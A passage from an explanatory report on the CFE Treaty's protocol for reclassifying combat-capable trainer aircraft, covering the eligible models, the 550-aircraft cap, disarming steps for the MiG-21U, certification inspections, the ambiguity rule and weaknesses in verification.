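The protocol describes its list as "final and not subject to revision". This was unusual for the CFE Treaty, under which the Joint Consultative Group had a duty to keep the main equipment lists up to date and could approve new ways of destroying equipment. As Koulik and Kokoski note, the group could also change the list of civilian jobs for converted tanks, which already included firefighting and quarrying.

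Neither the treaty nor the US commentary explains why the list of trainers is closed. One likely reason is the lack of a definition. If a state had proposed another model, the other states would have had no agreed standard to judge it by, and the proposal would have reopened the bargaining of 1990.

A second reason for closing the list was that newer aircraft would also age. The Pact's trainers qualified because they were versions of old aircraft, and by 2005 a state could have said of the MiG-29's trainer what the US commentary said of the MiG-23's. With an open list, each generation of two-seat fighters might have moved into the exempt category as its replacement arrived. Any state could have blocked this by withholding its consent, but other states could have pressed it to trade that consent for something else.

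The parties could change this rule under Article XX, which allowed amendments to the treaty and its protocols if all the parties approved and ratified them. The rewritten treaty of 1999, which never came into force, kept a protocol on reclassifying trainers, according to the text published by the OSCE, the European security organisation.

Because the list of eligible trainers was closed, a state that was willing to disarm its MiG-29 trainers permanently, and to let inspectors confirm it, received no credit under the treaty for doing so.

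### The caps of 550 and 130

Each state could reclassify no more than 550 aircraft, of which no more than 130 could be MiG-25Us. Aircraft with weapons or related equipment had to be totally disarmed and then certified, while those that had never had any needed only certification. The US commentary confirms that both groups counted toward the limit of 550.

The published accounts of the negotiations describe how the Soviet position on trainers developed but do not mention the number 550. According to the Senate committee's history of the talks, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections and Verification*, the Soviet Union at one stage wanted separate ceilings of 1,500 interceptors and 1,500 combat trainers, on top of 4,700 other combat aircraft. On 4 July 1990 it reduced the trainer ceiling to 750. In October it gave up both separate ceilings, and NATO agreed to raise the main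 ceiling to 6,800.

If the Soviet Union still wanted 1,500 interceptors in July, its proposal came to 6,950 aircraft for each alliance, only 150 more than the final ceiling. In effect, the October agreement moved interceptors and armed trainers into the main category and enlarged it to fit them. Each armed trainer then left room for one fewer fighter, so the Soviet air force had a good reason to disarm trainers and NATO had a reason to limit how many the Soviets could disarm.

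The cap of 550 aircraft applied to each state, so the six members of the Warsaw Pact could in theory have reclassified 3,300 between them. But the cap could restrict only the Soviet Union. Poland had the next largest air force, with 654 combat aircraft at signature, and would have had to disarm most of them to reach 550. The limit on the MiG-25U was just as clearly aimed at the Soviet Union, since no other member of either alliance had more than a few MiG-25s.

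No published source explains why the MiG-25U had its own limit, including the protocol itself, the US commentary, the Senate committee's report, and Koulik and Kokoski's study. The limit is odd because the MiG-25U was among the aircraft on the list least suited to combat. NATO may have worried that the airframe, which could fly higher and faster than almost anything in Western service, might be refitted for reconnaissance. Or 130 may simply have been close to the number that the Soviet Union had in Europe. Both explanations are guesses. Because of the limit, the Soviet Union had to find at least 420 aircraft among the other six models to use its full quota.

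The treaty did not usually cap the amount of equipment that a state could exempt by modifying it. The Soviet MT-LB, a lightly armoured vehicle, could carry an infantry squad or tow a gun. States could take any number of MT-LBs out of the count by removing seats and welding ammunition racks to the floor and side, also within 40 months. According to the US commentary, the Soviet Union reported at signature that it had already modified 8,900 of its 10,200 MT-LBs. The negotiators may have capped the trainer exemption but not this one because a rearmed MiG-23U would be a fighter, while an MT-LB secretly converted back would be a thinly armoured troop carrier.

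### The 40-month window

States had 40 months from the treaty's entry into force to reclassify their trainers, the same period as for all other reductions. A trainer counted toward the ceiling until its certification was complete, even if its weapons had already been removed.

Sources differ on when the period began. The Federation of American Scientists dates entry into force to July 1992, when the states began to apply the treaty provisionally. The Nuclear Threat Initiative gives the formal date of 9 November 1992, ten days after Belarus and Kazakhstan completed the ratifications. The states evidently counted from July, because the yearbook of the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH (1997) puts the deadline for reductions in November 1995. Counting from November 1992 would have put the deadline in March 1996.

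Koulik and Kokoski explain that each state also had to complete 25 per cent of its reductions in each category within 16 months and 60 per cent within 28. Reclassified trainers counted towards these interim targets, which made reclassification attractive to states with many trainers, since their air forces lost no airframes.

By the time the treaty entered into force, each state also had to tell all the others how many aircraft of each model it intended to disarm and certify, and how many it intended to certify without disarming. The other states could then see how many of its reductions would leave aircraft flying, and plan their inspections. The protocol refers only to what a state "intends" and does not specify whether the state could change its figures later.

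After the window closed, a state could not reclassify more aircraft, even if it had used only part of its quota. Any eligible trainer still armed would count as a combat aircraft for as long as the state kept it in the area.

### How much of the reduction trainers could cover

The Warsaw Pact had to remove 1,572 combat aircraft to reach its ceiling. The Congressional Budget Office, in a memorandum printed after Woolsey's *CFE Treaty Called "Some Reasonable and Decent Fences"*, wrote that the Pact would have to destroy all of them. This overlooked the protocol, under which one full quota of 550 reclassified trainers would cover 35 per cent of the total.

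The ceilings and the quota applied to individual states, so the national figures are more useful. The states revised their declarations in February 1991. The table combines the original figures from FAS with the revised ones from Koulik and Kokoski, and its last column uses the revised figures.

| State | Declared, November 1990 | Revised, February 1991 | National ceiling | Aircraft to remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
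| Soviet Union | 6,445 | 6,611 | 5,150 | 1,461 |
| Poland | 654 | 551 | 460 | 91 |
| Romania | 407 | 505 | 430 | 75 |
| Bulgaria | 387 | 243 | 235 | 8 |
| Czechoslovakia | 369 | 348 | 345 | 3 |
| Hungary | 110 | 110 | 180 | None (70 below its ceiling) |
| Group of 6 | 8,372 | 8,368 | 6,800 | 1,568 after allowing for Hungary |

On the original figures, the Soviet Union had to remove 1,295 aircraft, and reclassifying 550 trainers would have covered 42 per cent of them. On the revised figures, it had to remove 1,461, and the same 550 would have covered 38 per cent. Its allies had so few aircraft to remove that reclassification could in principle have covered them all, if they had enough eligible trainers. The whole group could have removed at most 727 aircraft this way, 550 of them Soviet and 177 from Poland, Romania, Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia.

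The Soviet Union could have combined reclassification with other ways to avoid destroying aircraft. The treaty allowed a state to use up to 5 per cent of its declared combat aircraft for ground instruction, or about 322 for the Soviet Union. It could put another 51 or so on static display. Reclassifying 550 trainers, the largest of these allowances, would have brought the total to 923 and left 538 of the 1,461 aircraft to destroy. Up to 200 of those could have been used as target drones.

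The protocol raised the number of fighters and former fighters that the Soviet Union could fly in the area from 5,150 to 5,700, or from 78 to 86 per cent of its revised total.

In the worst case for NATO, the Soviet Union would have used its whole quota and then secretly rearmed every reclassified aircraft, exceeding its ceiling by 550, or about 11 per cent. That would have been a serious violation, but it would not have restored the Warsaw Pact's old lead of more than 2,000 aircraft.

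### Why primary trainers had no cap

No such calculation is possible for primary trainers, which had no cap. Koulik and Kokoski thought exempting them would have no substantial effect on the military balance, because they were easy to tell apart from combat aircraft and could not easily acquire a combat capability. Trainers that looked like fighters were much harder to verify and required intrusive inspections.

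This was true of most primary trainers, though less true of armed ones such as the L-39ZA. Even the L-39ZA was slow and carried a light load, and a state would have needed a great many of them to match a few squadrons of MiG-23s. An unarmed MiG-23U already had the speed and airframe of a fighter and lacked only the equipment that its owner had removed. If inspectors missed a violation, each MiG-23U involved would do far more damage than a primary trainer.

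An air force could keep replacing its exempt primary trainers with new ones, but from November 1995 it could not certify another unarmed trainer when one crashed or wore out, so the stock of unarmed trainers could only shrink. The youngest design among them dated from the 1960s.

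## How a combat trainer was disarmed

If a combat-capable trainer had any of the components listed in Section III of the Protocol on Aircraft Reclassification, its owner had to totally disarm it before certifying it. Otherwise, the owner only had to certify it.

The US commentary, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, describes trainers that had never carried arms as needing only certification. The protocol's wording is slightly broader because it depends only on an aircraft's current equipment. An owner who had stripped a trainer of its weapons equipment years before the treaty could presumably have certified it without further work.

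The first time a state used certification alone for an aircraft, it still had to send the other parties a technical description of an armed version of the same type. Inspectors could then work out which spaces in the unarmed aircraft should be empty.

### What the owner had to remove

Total disarming had to leave the aircraft "incapable of further employment of any type of weapon system" and unable to operate electronic-warfare or reconnaissance equipment. A disarmed MiG-21U, for example, could not carry even a practice bomb. The rules were looser for primary trainers and helicopters. An L-39 could drop bombs and remain exempt. According to Koulik and Kokoski, a state could take a multi-purpose attack helicopter out of the count by removing its guided-weapons equipment, even though the helicopter could still carry guns, bombs and unguided rockets.

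The list of components, in the text transcribed by the Federation of American Scientists, covers the equipment an aircraft needs to carry, aim and release weapons. It does not mention bombs or missiles. Ground crews routinely attach and remove these, so their absence during an inspection would prove very little. A built-in cannon, such as the MiG-23U's, presumably had to be removed as well, since the pilot could otherwise still have fired it.

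The owner started with the fittings that hold weapons. These were hardpoints, which are strengthened places on the wing or fuselage where an aircraft can carry a load, and launching devices, which are the rails or tubes that missiles and rockets leave from. The owner had to remove any that served only weapons. Some hardpoints form part of the aircraft's structure, and removing them could weaken the wing, so the protocol let the owner disable them in place. The owner could keep hardpoints that also carry fuel tanks but had to disable any parts that worked only with weapons.

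The protocol does not specify how to make a hardpoint unusable. Plugging a bolt hole or grinding away the metal around it would probably have met the requirement, but a mechanic could remove a plug far more easily than replace the metal.

The next step was to remove the weapon controls, which are the cockpit panels and electrical units a pilot uses to select, arm and fire a weapon. Without them, the pilot cannot fire a missile carried under the wing.

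The owner also had to remove gunsights, weapon guidance units and other aiming equipment, unless they were "integral to navigation and flight control systems". This exception kept the aircraft safe to fly. It let owners keep little aiming equipment on the older jets, where the gunsight was usually a separate instrument. In many later aircraft, one computer handles both navigation and bomb-aiming, so the exception could have let an owner keep much of the aiming system. That may be another reason the negotiators limited the protocol to old designs.

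Owners also had to remove electronic-warfare and reconnaissance equipment, including jammers, cameras and their control panels. Although none of this equipment is a weapon, a MiG-25 trainer that kept its cameras would have been a reconnaissance aircraft that didn't count toward the ceiling. The protocol specifically includes the antennae, many of which are visible from outside, so an inspector could quickly see whether they were missing.

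Finally, the owner had to remove the wiring that served all these systems or, where this was not technically practicable, cut out sections of it in accessible places. Cutting out a section leaves a gap, so a mechanic cannot simply rejoin the two ends. The wiring was probably the most laborious part to restore, because it runs through the wings and fuselage, behind panels and around fuel tanks, whereas a mechanic can often unbolt an electronic unit and fit another.

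### The steps applied to a MiG-21U

The MiG-21U shows how disarming would have worked on a simple aircraft. *MiG-21 Trainers / Chinese J-7 / MiG-21 In Service* (Goebel, 2025) describes it as an early single-seat MiG-21 with as few changes as possible. The designers removed the cannon and rearranged the fuel tanks to make room for a second cockpit. *Mikojan i Guriewicz MiG-21 U, US, UM* (Placha Hetman, 2009) describes the aircraft Poland bought. The table applies Section III to the equipment in these two accounts, with the cockpit controls and wiring inferred from the weapons the aircraft could carry.

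| Equipment in Section III | What the MiG-21U had | What its owner would have had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon attachments | A pylon under each wing for a heat-seeking missile or another load; an attachment under the fuselage for a fuel tank or a machine-gun pod | Remove the pylons and missile rails and make any remaining weapon fittings unusable; keep the fuselage attachment for fuel only |
| Weapon controls | Controls for selecting, arming and firing weapons | Remove them from both cockpits |
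| Aiming equipment | An ASP-5ND gunsight and an SRD-5 radar, which measured the distance to a target | Remove both |
| Electronic-warfare and reconnaissance equipment | None mentioned in either account | Nothing, except perhaps remove the gun cameras |
| Wiring | Circuits between the cockpits, the aiming equipment and the pylons | Strip them out, or cut out sections where a mechanic could reach them |

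The attachment under the fuselage is the kind of general-purpose hardpoint that an owner could keep. Placha Hetman explains that Polish crews usually hung the gun pod under a wing because the extra fuel tank was under the fuselage. The pod held a 12.7 mm gun that weighed only 28 kg. Removing the pod would have disarmed the aircraft only until someone put it back, so the protocol also required the owner to deal with the fittings, controls and wiring.

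The gun cameras are harder to classify, and the protocol does not mention them. A MiG-21U preserved near Kraków has two fixed under its wings. The cameras film whatever the pilot aims at, so that an instructor can judge a practice attack afterwards. They are not weapons and would be of little use for reconnaissance. An owner could have argued for keeping them so that pupils could practise gunnery without a gun, but another state could have replied that they were aiming equipment.

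Disarming did not slow the aircraft down, because nothing in Section III affected the engine, wings, fuel system or flying controls. Goebel writes that the MiG-21U performed about as well as the fighter it was based on, and in 1965 Soviet women pilots set climb and altitude records in an early example with a more powerful engine. A later version, the MiG-21UM, could reach 2,175 km/h and climb to 17,300 metres.

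The owner could no longer use a disarmed aircraft to teach pupils to fire missiles or drop bombs. An air force that still wanted to teach this in two-seat fighters had to keep some of them armed, and each of those counted towards its ceiling.

### The file sent 42 days in advance

At least 42 days before a state disarmed its first aircraft of a listed model, it had to send all the other parties a technical file with three parts:

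- a block diagram of the main weapon, electronic-warfare and reconnaissance components, with the function of each and the connections between them
- a general description of the disarming process and a list of the components to be removed
- two photographs for each of those components, one showing it in the aircraft and the other showing the same place after its removal

For a MiG-21U, the diagram would have shown how the radar supplied the gunsight with the distance to the target, and how the cockpit controls connected to the pylons. One pair of photographs would have shown the gunsight in front of the pilot and then the empty mounting after its removal.

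According to the US commentary, the file let the other states judge in advance whether the planned work was adequate, and it made the disarmed aircraft easier to inspect. Inspectors especially needed this help because they had no right to watch the disarming and could examine only the result. A state that noticed the plan left a firing circuit intact had six weeks to raise the matter before work began. Under the protocol it could not veto the plan, but it could object later when the owner certified the aircraft.

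The owner had to supply photographs of the empty spaces at least 42 days before disarming the first aircraft, so mechanics must already have removed the components from at least one aircraft. They may have reinstalled them afterwards, or left that aircraft partly stripped until the 42 days had passed. Neither the protocol nor the US commentary specifies which.

The protocol required one file for each listed model, not one for each aircraft, but aircraft of the same model could differ. Goebel describes three successive versions of the MiG-21 trainer. The MiG-21US, which replaced the original in production in 1966, could have four pylons instead of two. The MiG-21UM followed in 1971 with updated electronics. The protocol's "MiG-21U" presumably covers all three, and its wording does not clearly require a separate file for each. If the file contained only a diagram of the oldest version, it could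 have been a poor guide for inspecting the newest.

A state using certification alone had to supply the same three items, based on an armed version of the aircraft, but the 42-day deadline did not apply. The requirement for photographs of empty spaces also applied, so the state needed access to an armed version with the components removed, even if all its own trainers of that type had left the factory without weapons.

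NATO would have learned something from the files about how Soviet weapon systems fitted together. This probably did Moscow little harm, because almost every foreign air force that bought the MiG-21 also received some of the trainers.

### How destruction differed

Most other methods of reduction permanently grounded an aircraft. The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* allowed a state to destroy a combat aircraft by cutting its fuselage into three pieces, severing the nose just in front of the cockpit and the tail near the middle of the wing. The cuts could not follow the factory assembly joints, since a workshop might then have reassembled the pieces. Alternatively, the state could crush the whole fuselage until its height, width or length had shrunk by at least 30 per cent.

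The treaty let each state choose its own tools for both destruction and disarming. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol*, another part of the US commentary, explains that a state could blow up its equipment with either plastic explosive or TNT, as long as the result met the standard. Inspectors could measure whether destruction met that standard. A state cutting up a tank's gun, for example, had to sever the barrel within 100 millimetres of the breech ring. Even converting the Soviet MT-LB armoured vehicle required welds at six or more points. Section III contains no such figures and does not specify how much wire the owner had to cut out or how badly to damage a hardpoint.

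As a general principle, a state had to reduce its equipment in a way that would preclude its "further use or restoration for military purposes", unless the reduction protocol provided otherwise. US officials called this provision critical because it would help settle disputes about whether a state had followed the detailed destruction procedures.

The case for applying this principle to disarmed trainers is weak. Reclassification was also a form of reduction, but its purpose was to let air forces keep using the aircraft for military training. The reclassification protocol had its own standard, which was that the aircraft could no longer use weapons. The phrase "further employment" suggests that the disarming was meant to last, but the protocol does not contain the word "permanent" or require that the work be irreversible.

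The protocol also does not require the owner to destroy the removed parts. A state could legally store the gunsights and pylons from its disarmed trainers. It could also salvage such parts from fighters it destroyed, because only the fuselage had to go to the reduction site. Several states had insisted on their right to keep even the wings. According to Goebel, the MiG-21U's electronics were much like those of the early single-seat version, so an air force scrapping old MiG-21s might have acquired spares for rearming its trainers.

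The negotiators did guard against repair with spare parts when they wrote the rules for artillery. Some guns have replaceable barrels, and an army that destroyed only the barrel could fit a new one to the remaining breech. States therefore had to destroy both the barrel and the breech.

### Whether a state could rearm the aircraft

No government or research institute seems to have published an estimate of how long rearming one of these trainers would take. Arguments about this have to be based on what the protocol required, what is known about the aircraft, and what officials and analysts wrote about similar equipment.

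Rearming would probably have been slow. Mechanics would have had to open up each aircraft, replace the missing wiring, refit the controls and aiming equipment, repair or replace the disabled hardpoints, and test everything on the ground and in the air. One aircraft might not have taken long, but an air force would have needed to rearm a great many to change the military balance. It would also have needed weapons, ground crews to load them and pilots who had practised using them.

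Some of this work would have been easy to see. New pylons and antennae would have shown on the outside of the aircraft, and an inspector could have compared the cockpit with the photographs on file. If the panel that used to hold the weapon switches was no longer blank, the owner would have had to explain why.

However, the owner had kept everything that was hardest to make, including a working airframe and engine. The owner also had the original parts, the drawings and a workshop that had recently removed the same equipment. The MiG-21UM's electronics were on pull-out racks for easier maintenance, which would also have made refitting easier. Where the owner had cut the wiring only in accessible places, mechanics could reach the cuts to repair them.

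A state in a hurry could also have restored only part of the aircraft's combat equipment, leaving out the ranging radar and fitting just enough to drop bombs inaccurately or fire a simple missile. Mechanics could have done the internal work in a hangar and added the pylons last, so visible signs of rearmament might have appeared only shortly before the aircraft was ready.

Contemporary assessments of other weapons give this argument some support. Koulik and Kokoski report that NATO objected to exempting Soviet Mi-24 reconnaissance helicopters because they could be "converted to attack helicopters quickly". It accepted the exemption because there were so few of them. Koulik and Kokoski also cite an estimate that soldiers could take a tank out of storage in about three hours, or six if its turret was 200 kilometres away. That estimate is a poor guide to how long it would take to rearm a trainer,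 because a stored tank was complete or in large pieces that fitted together, while a disarmed trainer had lost its wiring.

Laser range-finders, which help tank crews aim, are a closer comparison. Koulik and Kokoski discuss the idea of limiting them, which they attribute to the analyst I. Oelrich. They conclude that inspections would not be effective even if inspectors could look inside the tanks, because an army could fit the devices fairly quickly after the inspectors left. The same objection applies to a trainer's gunsight, though less to its wiring and hardpoints.

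American civil aviation rules cover some of the same aircraft. The FAA's *Experimental Airworthiness Certification of Certain Former Military Aircraft* (2015) advises that private owners of former military jets must "permanently demilitarize" them before they can get a certificate to fly, unless they need the equipment for approved research. The FAA's civil register includes the MiG-15, MiG-21 and Su-27. The agency is concerned about accidents, such as a gun firing or a load falling off, rather than secret rearmament. It refers owners to the aircraft's maintenance and weapons manuals to identify which parts to remove, much as the CFE file used a diagram and a list of parts.

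These rules show that a former fighter can fly well without its weapon systems. But few private collectors have access to missiles or a military repair depot. The Soviet air force had both, so cutting the same wire would have done less to stop it from rearming an aircraft.

A competent air force could probably have rearmed a few trainers fairly easily, and perhaps unnoticed. Rearming several hundred would have been a much larger job, spread across many airfields and workshops, and so harder to hide. Disarming gave the other states time to discover a violation, but only if they kept checking the aircraft after certification.

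All the listed aircraft had to go through the same disarming steps, but a MiG-23U or Su-17U would have been more worth rearming than a MiG-21U. The MiG-21U had no built-in gun and, according to Goebel, gave the instructor in the back seat a poor view forward.

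## How other states could check the result

The CFE Treaty created no international inspectorate, so each state certified its own trainers by notifying the other states and giving them a chance to examine the aircraft. The rules are in Section IX of the Protocol on Inspection, which the Foreign and Commonwealth Office printed with the treaty. The same rules applied to helicopters that a state had converted so they could no longer fire guided weapons.

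### The timetable for one batch

Suppose an air force had disarmed 20 MiG-21Us and wanted to remove them from its count. The table shows a possible timetable, assuming certification began as early as the rules allowed and lasted two days.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The owner notifies all the other states of the coming certification |
| 11 | Last day for another state to announce an inspection |
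| 15 | Inspectors arrive and certification begins |
| 17 | Inspectors leave and certification ends |
| 24 | Last day for the owner to send its completion notice |
| 54 | Last day for any state to declare an ambiguity |

The first notice had to go out at least 15 days before certification. It gave the site and its coordinates, the dates, and each aircraft's model, manufacturer's serial number, previous unit and receiving unit. It also gave the place where inspectors should enter the country and the latest time they could arrive.

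A state had to announce its inspection team, with the inspectors' names and passport numbers, at least 96 hours before arrival. The owner had to acknowledge the announcement within three hours and copy it to all the other parties at once. The owner did not have to accept more than one team at a time at each site, but a team could include inspectors from several states. Article XIV barred states from inspecting their own allies as a way of defeating verification, so Bulgaria, for example, could not legally send a team to a Soviet site just to keep NATO out.

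A team of up to nine inspectors could split into three groups and spend two days at the site. With 20 aircraft to examine, each group would have had six or seven. Inspectors could bring cameras, tape measures, torches, binoculars and laptop computers, but needed the owner's approval for anything not on the protocol's list.

Inspectors could check the serial number, and the owner had to let them climb into the cockpit and look around the interior if they asked. Their escorts also had to remove, on request, any access panel covering a place from which mechanics had taken components or wiring. Inspectors could then compare each empty space with the photographs in the file that the owner had sent before disarming began.

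Inspectors of reclassified trainers had no right to ask for equipment to be switched on. Inspectors of converted helicopters could ask to see a weapon component working, although the owner could refuse. The negotiators may have thought such a test pointless for a trainer, which should have had no weapon system left.

The rules on photographs were more restrictive. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, another part of the US commentary, inspectors could photograph equipment to record its presence if they told the escorts in advance. They needed permission to photograph the inside of a hangar, unless they were documenting an ambiguity that the escorts had not resolved. Even then, the escorts could forbid pictures of anything they had designated as sensitive. The protocol does not specifically mention photographs inside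 a cockpit.

To document an ambiguity, inspectors had to use an instant camera, presumably so that both sides could see the picture before the team left. The owner could cover sensitive items, but only where this did not conflict with the rest of the treaty. Covering the place where a gunsight had been, for example, would have prevented inspectors from checking that it had been removed.

Before leaving, the team wrote a standard report with the dates, the models and any serial numbers it had recorded. The escorts could add comments and had an hour to countersign. Nobody could publish the findings without the inspecting state's consent.

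The owner had seven days after certification ended to send its completion notice. The notice repeated the number of aircraft, their models and serial numbers, and the site, and gave the actual dates and the receiving units. If no state declared an ambiguity within 30 days of receiving the notice, the reclassification was complete.

The whole procedure could therefore take nearly eight weeks, during which the aircraft still counted as combat aircraft. To be sure of meeting the November 1995 deadline, an owner would have had to send the first notice for its last batch by late September.

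### Why inspectors could not watch the disarming

Inspectors could check only the result when a state reclassified a trainer. When a state destroyed a combat aircraft, they could stay at the site throughout the work, and they could put their own marks on the aircraft beforehand and look for them afterwards.

The US commentary confirms this difference but doesn't explain it. One likely reason is that a disarmed trainer remained available for inspection. The remains of a destroyed fighter had to stay at the site for only three days after the reporting period ended, and could then be scrapped. An inspector who wasn't there when a fighter was cut up might never be able to confirm it, but could still see the empty mounting for a trainer's gunsight years later.

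Cost was probably another reason. Mechanics might have needed weeks to strip the wiring from a large batch of aircraft, and the owner would have had to house and escort a foreign team throughout. Secrecy was probably a smaller concern, because the owner had already sent the other states its technical file.

Later inspectors depended heavily on that file. If the owner had left a component off its list, they would have had to recognise it among the aircraft's other equipment without a picture. A team that watched the mechanics work might have noticed that they never touched a particular bundle of wires.

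States also had more freedom over where to certify aircraft than where to destroy them. A state could run no more than 20 reduction sites at once, and only two during the first 120 days. According to the Federation of American Scientists, negotiators used the separate term "certification sites" so that states would not have to declare them as reduction sites. An air force could therefore certify its trainers at an ordinary airfield in the area of application, or share a site with an ally.

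### Why inspections were unlimited but optional

The treaty set each state's quota of ordinary inspections according to its number of "objects of verification", mostly military units and facilities that held treaty-limited equipment. During the three-year reduction period, a state had to accept inspections equal to 10 per cent of that number each year. The figure later rose to 15 per cent.

Certification inspections did not count towards these quotas, so NATO did not have to give up a visit to a tank regiment or fighter base each time it wanted to examine a batch of trainers. The owner could not refuse a certification inspection, though it could refuse a "challenge inspection" of an area outside its declared sites.

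In theory, the owner could face an unlimited number of inspections, but it could control the burden by choosing the place, dates and size of each batch. For example, it could invite inspectors to see 50 aircraft at once instead of ten on five occasions. The inspecting state paid for its team's travel to and from the point of entry, and the owner provided food, lodging and transport inside the country.

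If no inspectors came, the reclassification could still take effect, so other states could not block it by refusing to send any. This also spared them the expense of sending inspectors to every certification. A state preparing a batch of aircraft could not be sure that no inspectors would come, so it had a reason to disarm every aircraft properly.

However, the 96-hour rule weakened this deterrent. If no state had announced a team four days before the deadline for arrival, the owner knew that nobody would inspect that batch and could have certified aircraft with their firing circuits intact. Other states could have discovered this only during a later visit to the aircraft's base.

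### How one state could block a reclassification

Within 30 days after the completion notice, any state could stop the process by telling the others that it saw an ambiguity in the certification. The aircraft then stayed in the count until the parties resolved the matter.

The protocol does not define "ambiguity". It does not require the objecting state to inspect the aircraft first, present evidence or name the component that concerns it. It sets no deadline for settling the matter and does not specify who decides when it is settled. It is also unclear whether doubts about one aircraft would delay the rest of its batch.

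In commentary reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, US officials wrote that a state could "unilaterally delay and even prevent" a reclassification by raising an ambiguity and not resolving it. They added that the matter could go to the Joint Consultative Group.

The OSCE's *Joint Consultative Group*, a short official description of that body, lists resolving ambiguities first among the group's aims. But the group could act only by consensus, which the treaty defines as no objection from any state's representative. The objecting state had a seat in the group, so it could also block a decision that its objection was unfounded.

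A fighter destroyed in the ordinary way left the count once its owner had carried out the procedure and sent the required notice, with no risk that a dispute would keep it there. Aircraft used as target drones were the closest parallel to reclassified trainers. If their destruction was in doubt, they also stayed in the count until the parties had settled the matter.

There was a good case for allowing a single state to object. An unjustified exemption could leave a usable combat aircraft outside the count indefinitely, while an unjustified objection did limited damage because the owner could keep flying the trainer and scrap another aircraft to stay within its ceiling. The 30-day limit protected the owner, since no state could use this procedure to reopen a certification years later.

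The obvious alternatives to the objection rule also had problems. NATO had 16 of the 22 votes, so the Soviet Union would have been very unlikely to accept a majority decision. An independent arbiter would have needed technical staff and the authority to overrule governments. NATO members also had some reason to object sparingly, because the same rule covered converted helicopters, including any of their own.

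Still, a state could have abused the rule and lost almost nothing by doing so. It could have objected to a batch of Soviet trainers over an unrelated quarrel, then offered to withdraw the objection in return for a concession. The threat would have been strongest near the end of the 40 months. If the Soviet Union had been relying on 100 trainers to get down to its ceiling, a late objection would have left it 100 aircraft over the limit, with little time to destroy others instead.

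The negotiators could have reduced this danger while keeping the protection by requiring the objecting state to identify the suspect component and giving the owner a right to a second inspection within a fixed time. These changes would not have settled a dispute between determined opponents, but they would have made an objection harder to sustain without evidence.

### Reports and inspections after certification

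After certification, the owner listed its unarmed trainers unit by unit in the same annual report as its primary trainers, but in a separate column. The report gave the number of aircraft but not their serial numbers, so inspectors would have had to check the completion notices to find out whether a particular MiG-21U had been certified. Unlike the protocol on helicopters, the one on trainers did not require a permanent serial number stamped into the main structure of the airframe.

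Section VI, paragraph 31 of the Protocol on Inspection let other states keep checking the aircraft after certification. If inspectors on a later site inspection found a trainer of a listed model that their escorts described as certified, they could enter the cockpit, check the serial number and have the panels removed, just as they could at certification. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the purpose was to ensure that these aircraft "remain unarmed".

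An unarmed trainer therefore faced closer inspection than an armed fighter. For most equipment, inspectors could confirm only the number and type. According to the US commentary, they could not demand access to an F-16 to find out whether it was an A or a C model. Primary trainers also had no equivalent of paragraph 31.

For an ordinary inspection, teams gave at least 36 hours' notice before arriving in the country, but did not have to say which site they would visit. They named the site between one and 16 hours after arriving. The inspected state then had to get them there within nine hours, or 15 if the terrain was difficult. An individual base might therefore have only a few hours to prepare.

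Inspectors could choose from a list of objects of verification, but a unit or airfield had to hold equipment limited by the treaty to be on it. A flying school with 40 unarmed trainers and no combat aircraft would have been left out. The negotiators seem to have had such places in mind, because their definition of a "military airfield" includes one where at least six unarmed trainers regularly operate. However, the US commentary is clear that an airfield also needs some limited equipment to be an object of verification.

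A single armed trainer permanently based at the school would have opened the school to inspection. If none were based there, other states would have had to request a challenge inspection, which the owner could refuse.

### What these checks could miss

The table lists some ways in which an owner might have cheated and the check most likely to expose each one.

| Violation | Most likely to be exposed by | Main weakness |
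|---|---|---|
| Leaving weapon wiring or controls in place at certification | Opening the panels at the certification site | Inspectors might not come, or might not recognise a component missing from the file |
| Passing off an armed trainer as one that had been certified | Comparing its serial number with the completion notices | The annual report gave only totals |
| Rearming trainers at a base with combat aircraft | An internal inspection during a site visit | Visits were infrequent, and the owner could fly the trainers out first |
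| Rearming trainers at a base without limited equipment | A challenge inspection | The owner could refuse |
| Rearming trainers east of the Urals and bringing them back | An internal inspection after their return | Inspectors could not visit the place where the work was done |

A state that rearmed its trainers after certification might have had a long time before the next inspection. With an annual quota of 15 per cent, inspectors who spread their visits evenly would have reached each site about once every six or seven years. But they could also return to a suspicious base soon after leaving it.

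Even a well-timed visit might have failed, because an owner could move rearmed trainers much faster than it could strip out their wiring again. The site inspection rules did not require the owner to keep its trainers on the ground while a team was travelling. If combat aircraft were missing from a base, the escorts had to explain where they were. If more than 15 per cent were missing, the team could follow them to their temporary location. Neither rule covered aircraft classed as unarmed trainers, so the owner could have flown the rearmed ones to another airfield without explaining their absence.

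Inspectors would also have had difficulty finding stored weapon parts. Escorts could keep inspectors out of rooms with doors no more than two metres wide and out of containers with at least one dimension under two metres. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two-metre limit came from the width of the smallest towed gun covered by the treaty. It helped inspectors find complete weapons, but parts such as gunsights and control panels could be stored where escorts could refuse access.

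Finding such parts would not have proved a violation, since owners could legally keep them. Koulik and Kokoski note that the treaty did not provide for continuous monitoring of permanent production or storage facilities. Other states therefore had no regular way to tell whether an air force was keeping a few spare gunsights or several hundred complete sets of equipment for rearming its trainers.

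Other states could also use satellites and other intelligence, and the treaty prohibited interference with them. Satellites could help count the aircraft at an airfield or detect unusual movements between bases, but they could not show whether mechanics had reconnected a firing circuit behind a panel.

These checks would have worked best against a large, slow rearmament programme at ordinary fighter bases. Inspectors could have looked inside any of hundreds of aircraft over months or years, and finding new weapon wiring in just one could have exposed the whole programme. The checks offered much less protection against an air force that stored the parts, waited for a crisis and rearmed its trainers between inspections.

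If inspectors found a rearmed trainer, they could question their escorts, photograph the evidence and record it in their report. The dispute could then go to the Joint Consultative Group, which decided by consensus. In the 30 days after certification, that rule allowed a single doubtful state to keep a trainer in the count, but afterwards it allowed the accused state to block any finding against itself.

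The other parties could still press the owner for an explanation or, in a serious case, withdraw from the treaty. The group also depended on its members attending. Felgenhauer (2015), in *A Treaty That Ended the Cold War in Europe Is Denounced in Moscow*, reported that Russia announced in March 2015 that it would stop attending.

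## How the exemption and the protocol worked in practice

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, before the 40-month window for reclassifying trainers opened. It had owned most of the eligible aircraft and was the only country the cap of 550 could have limited. Its successor states had to divide its rights under the treaty before any of them could decide which trainers to disarm.

### Dividing the Soviet allowance

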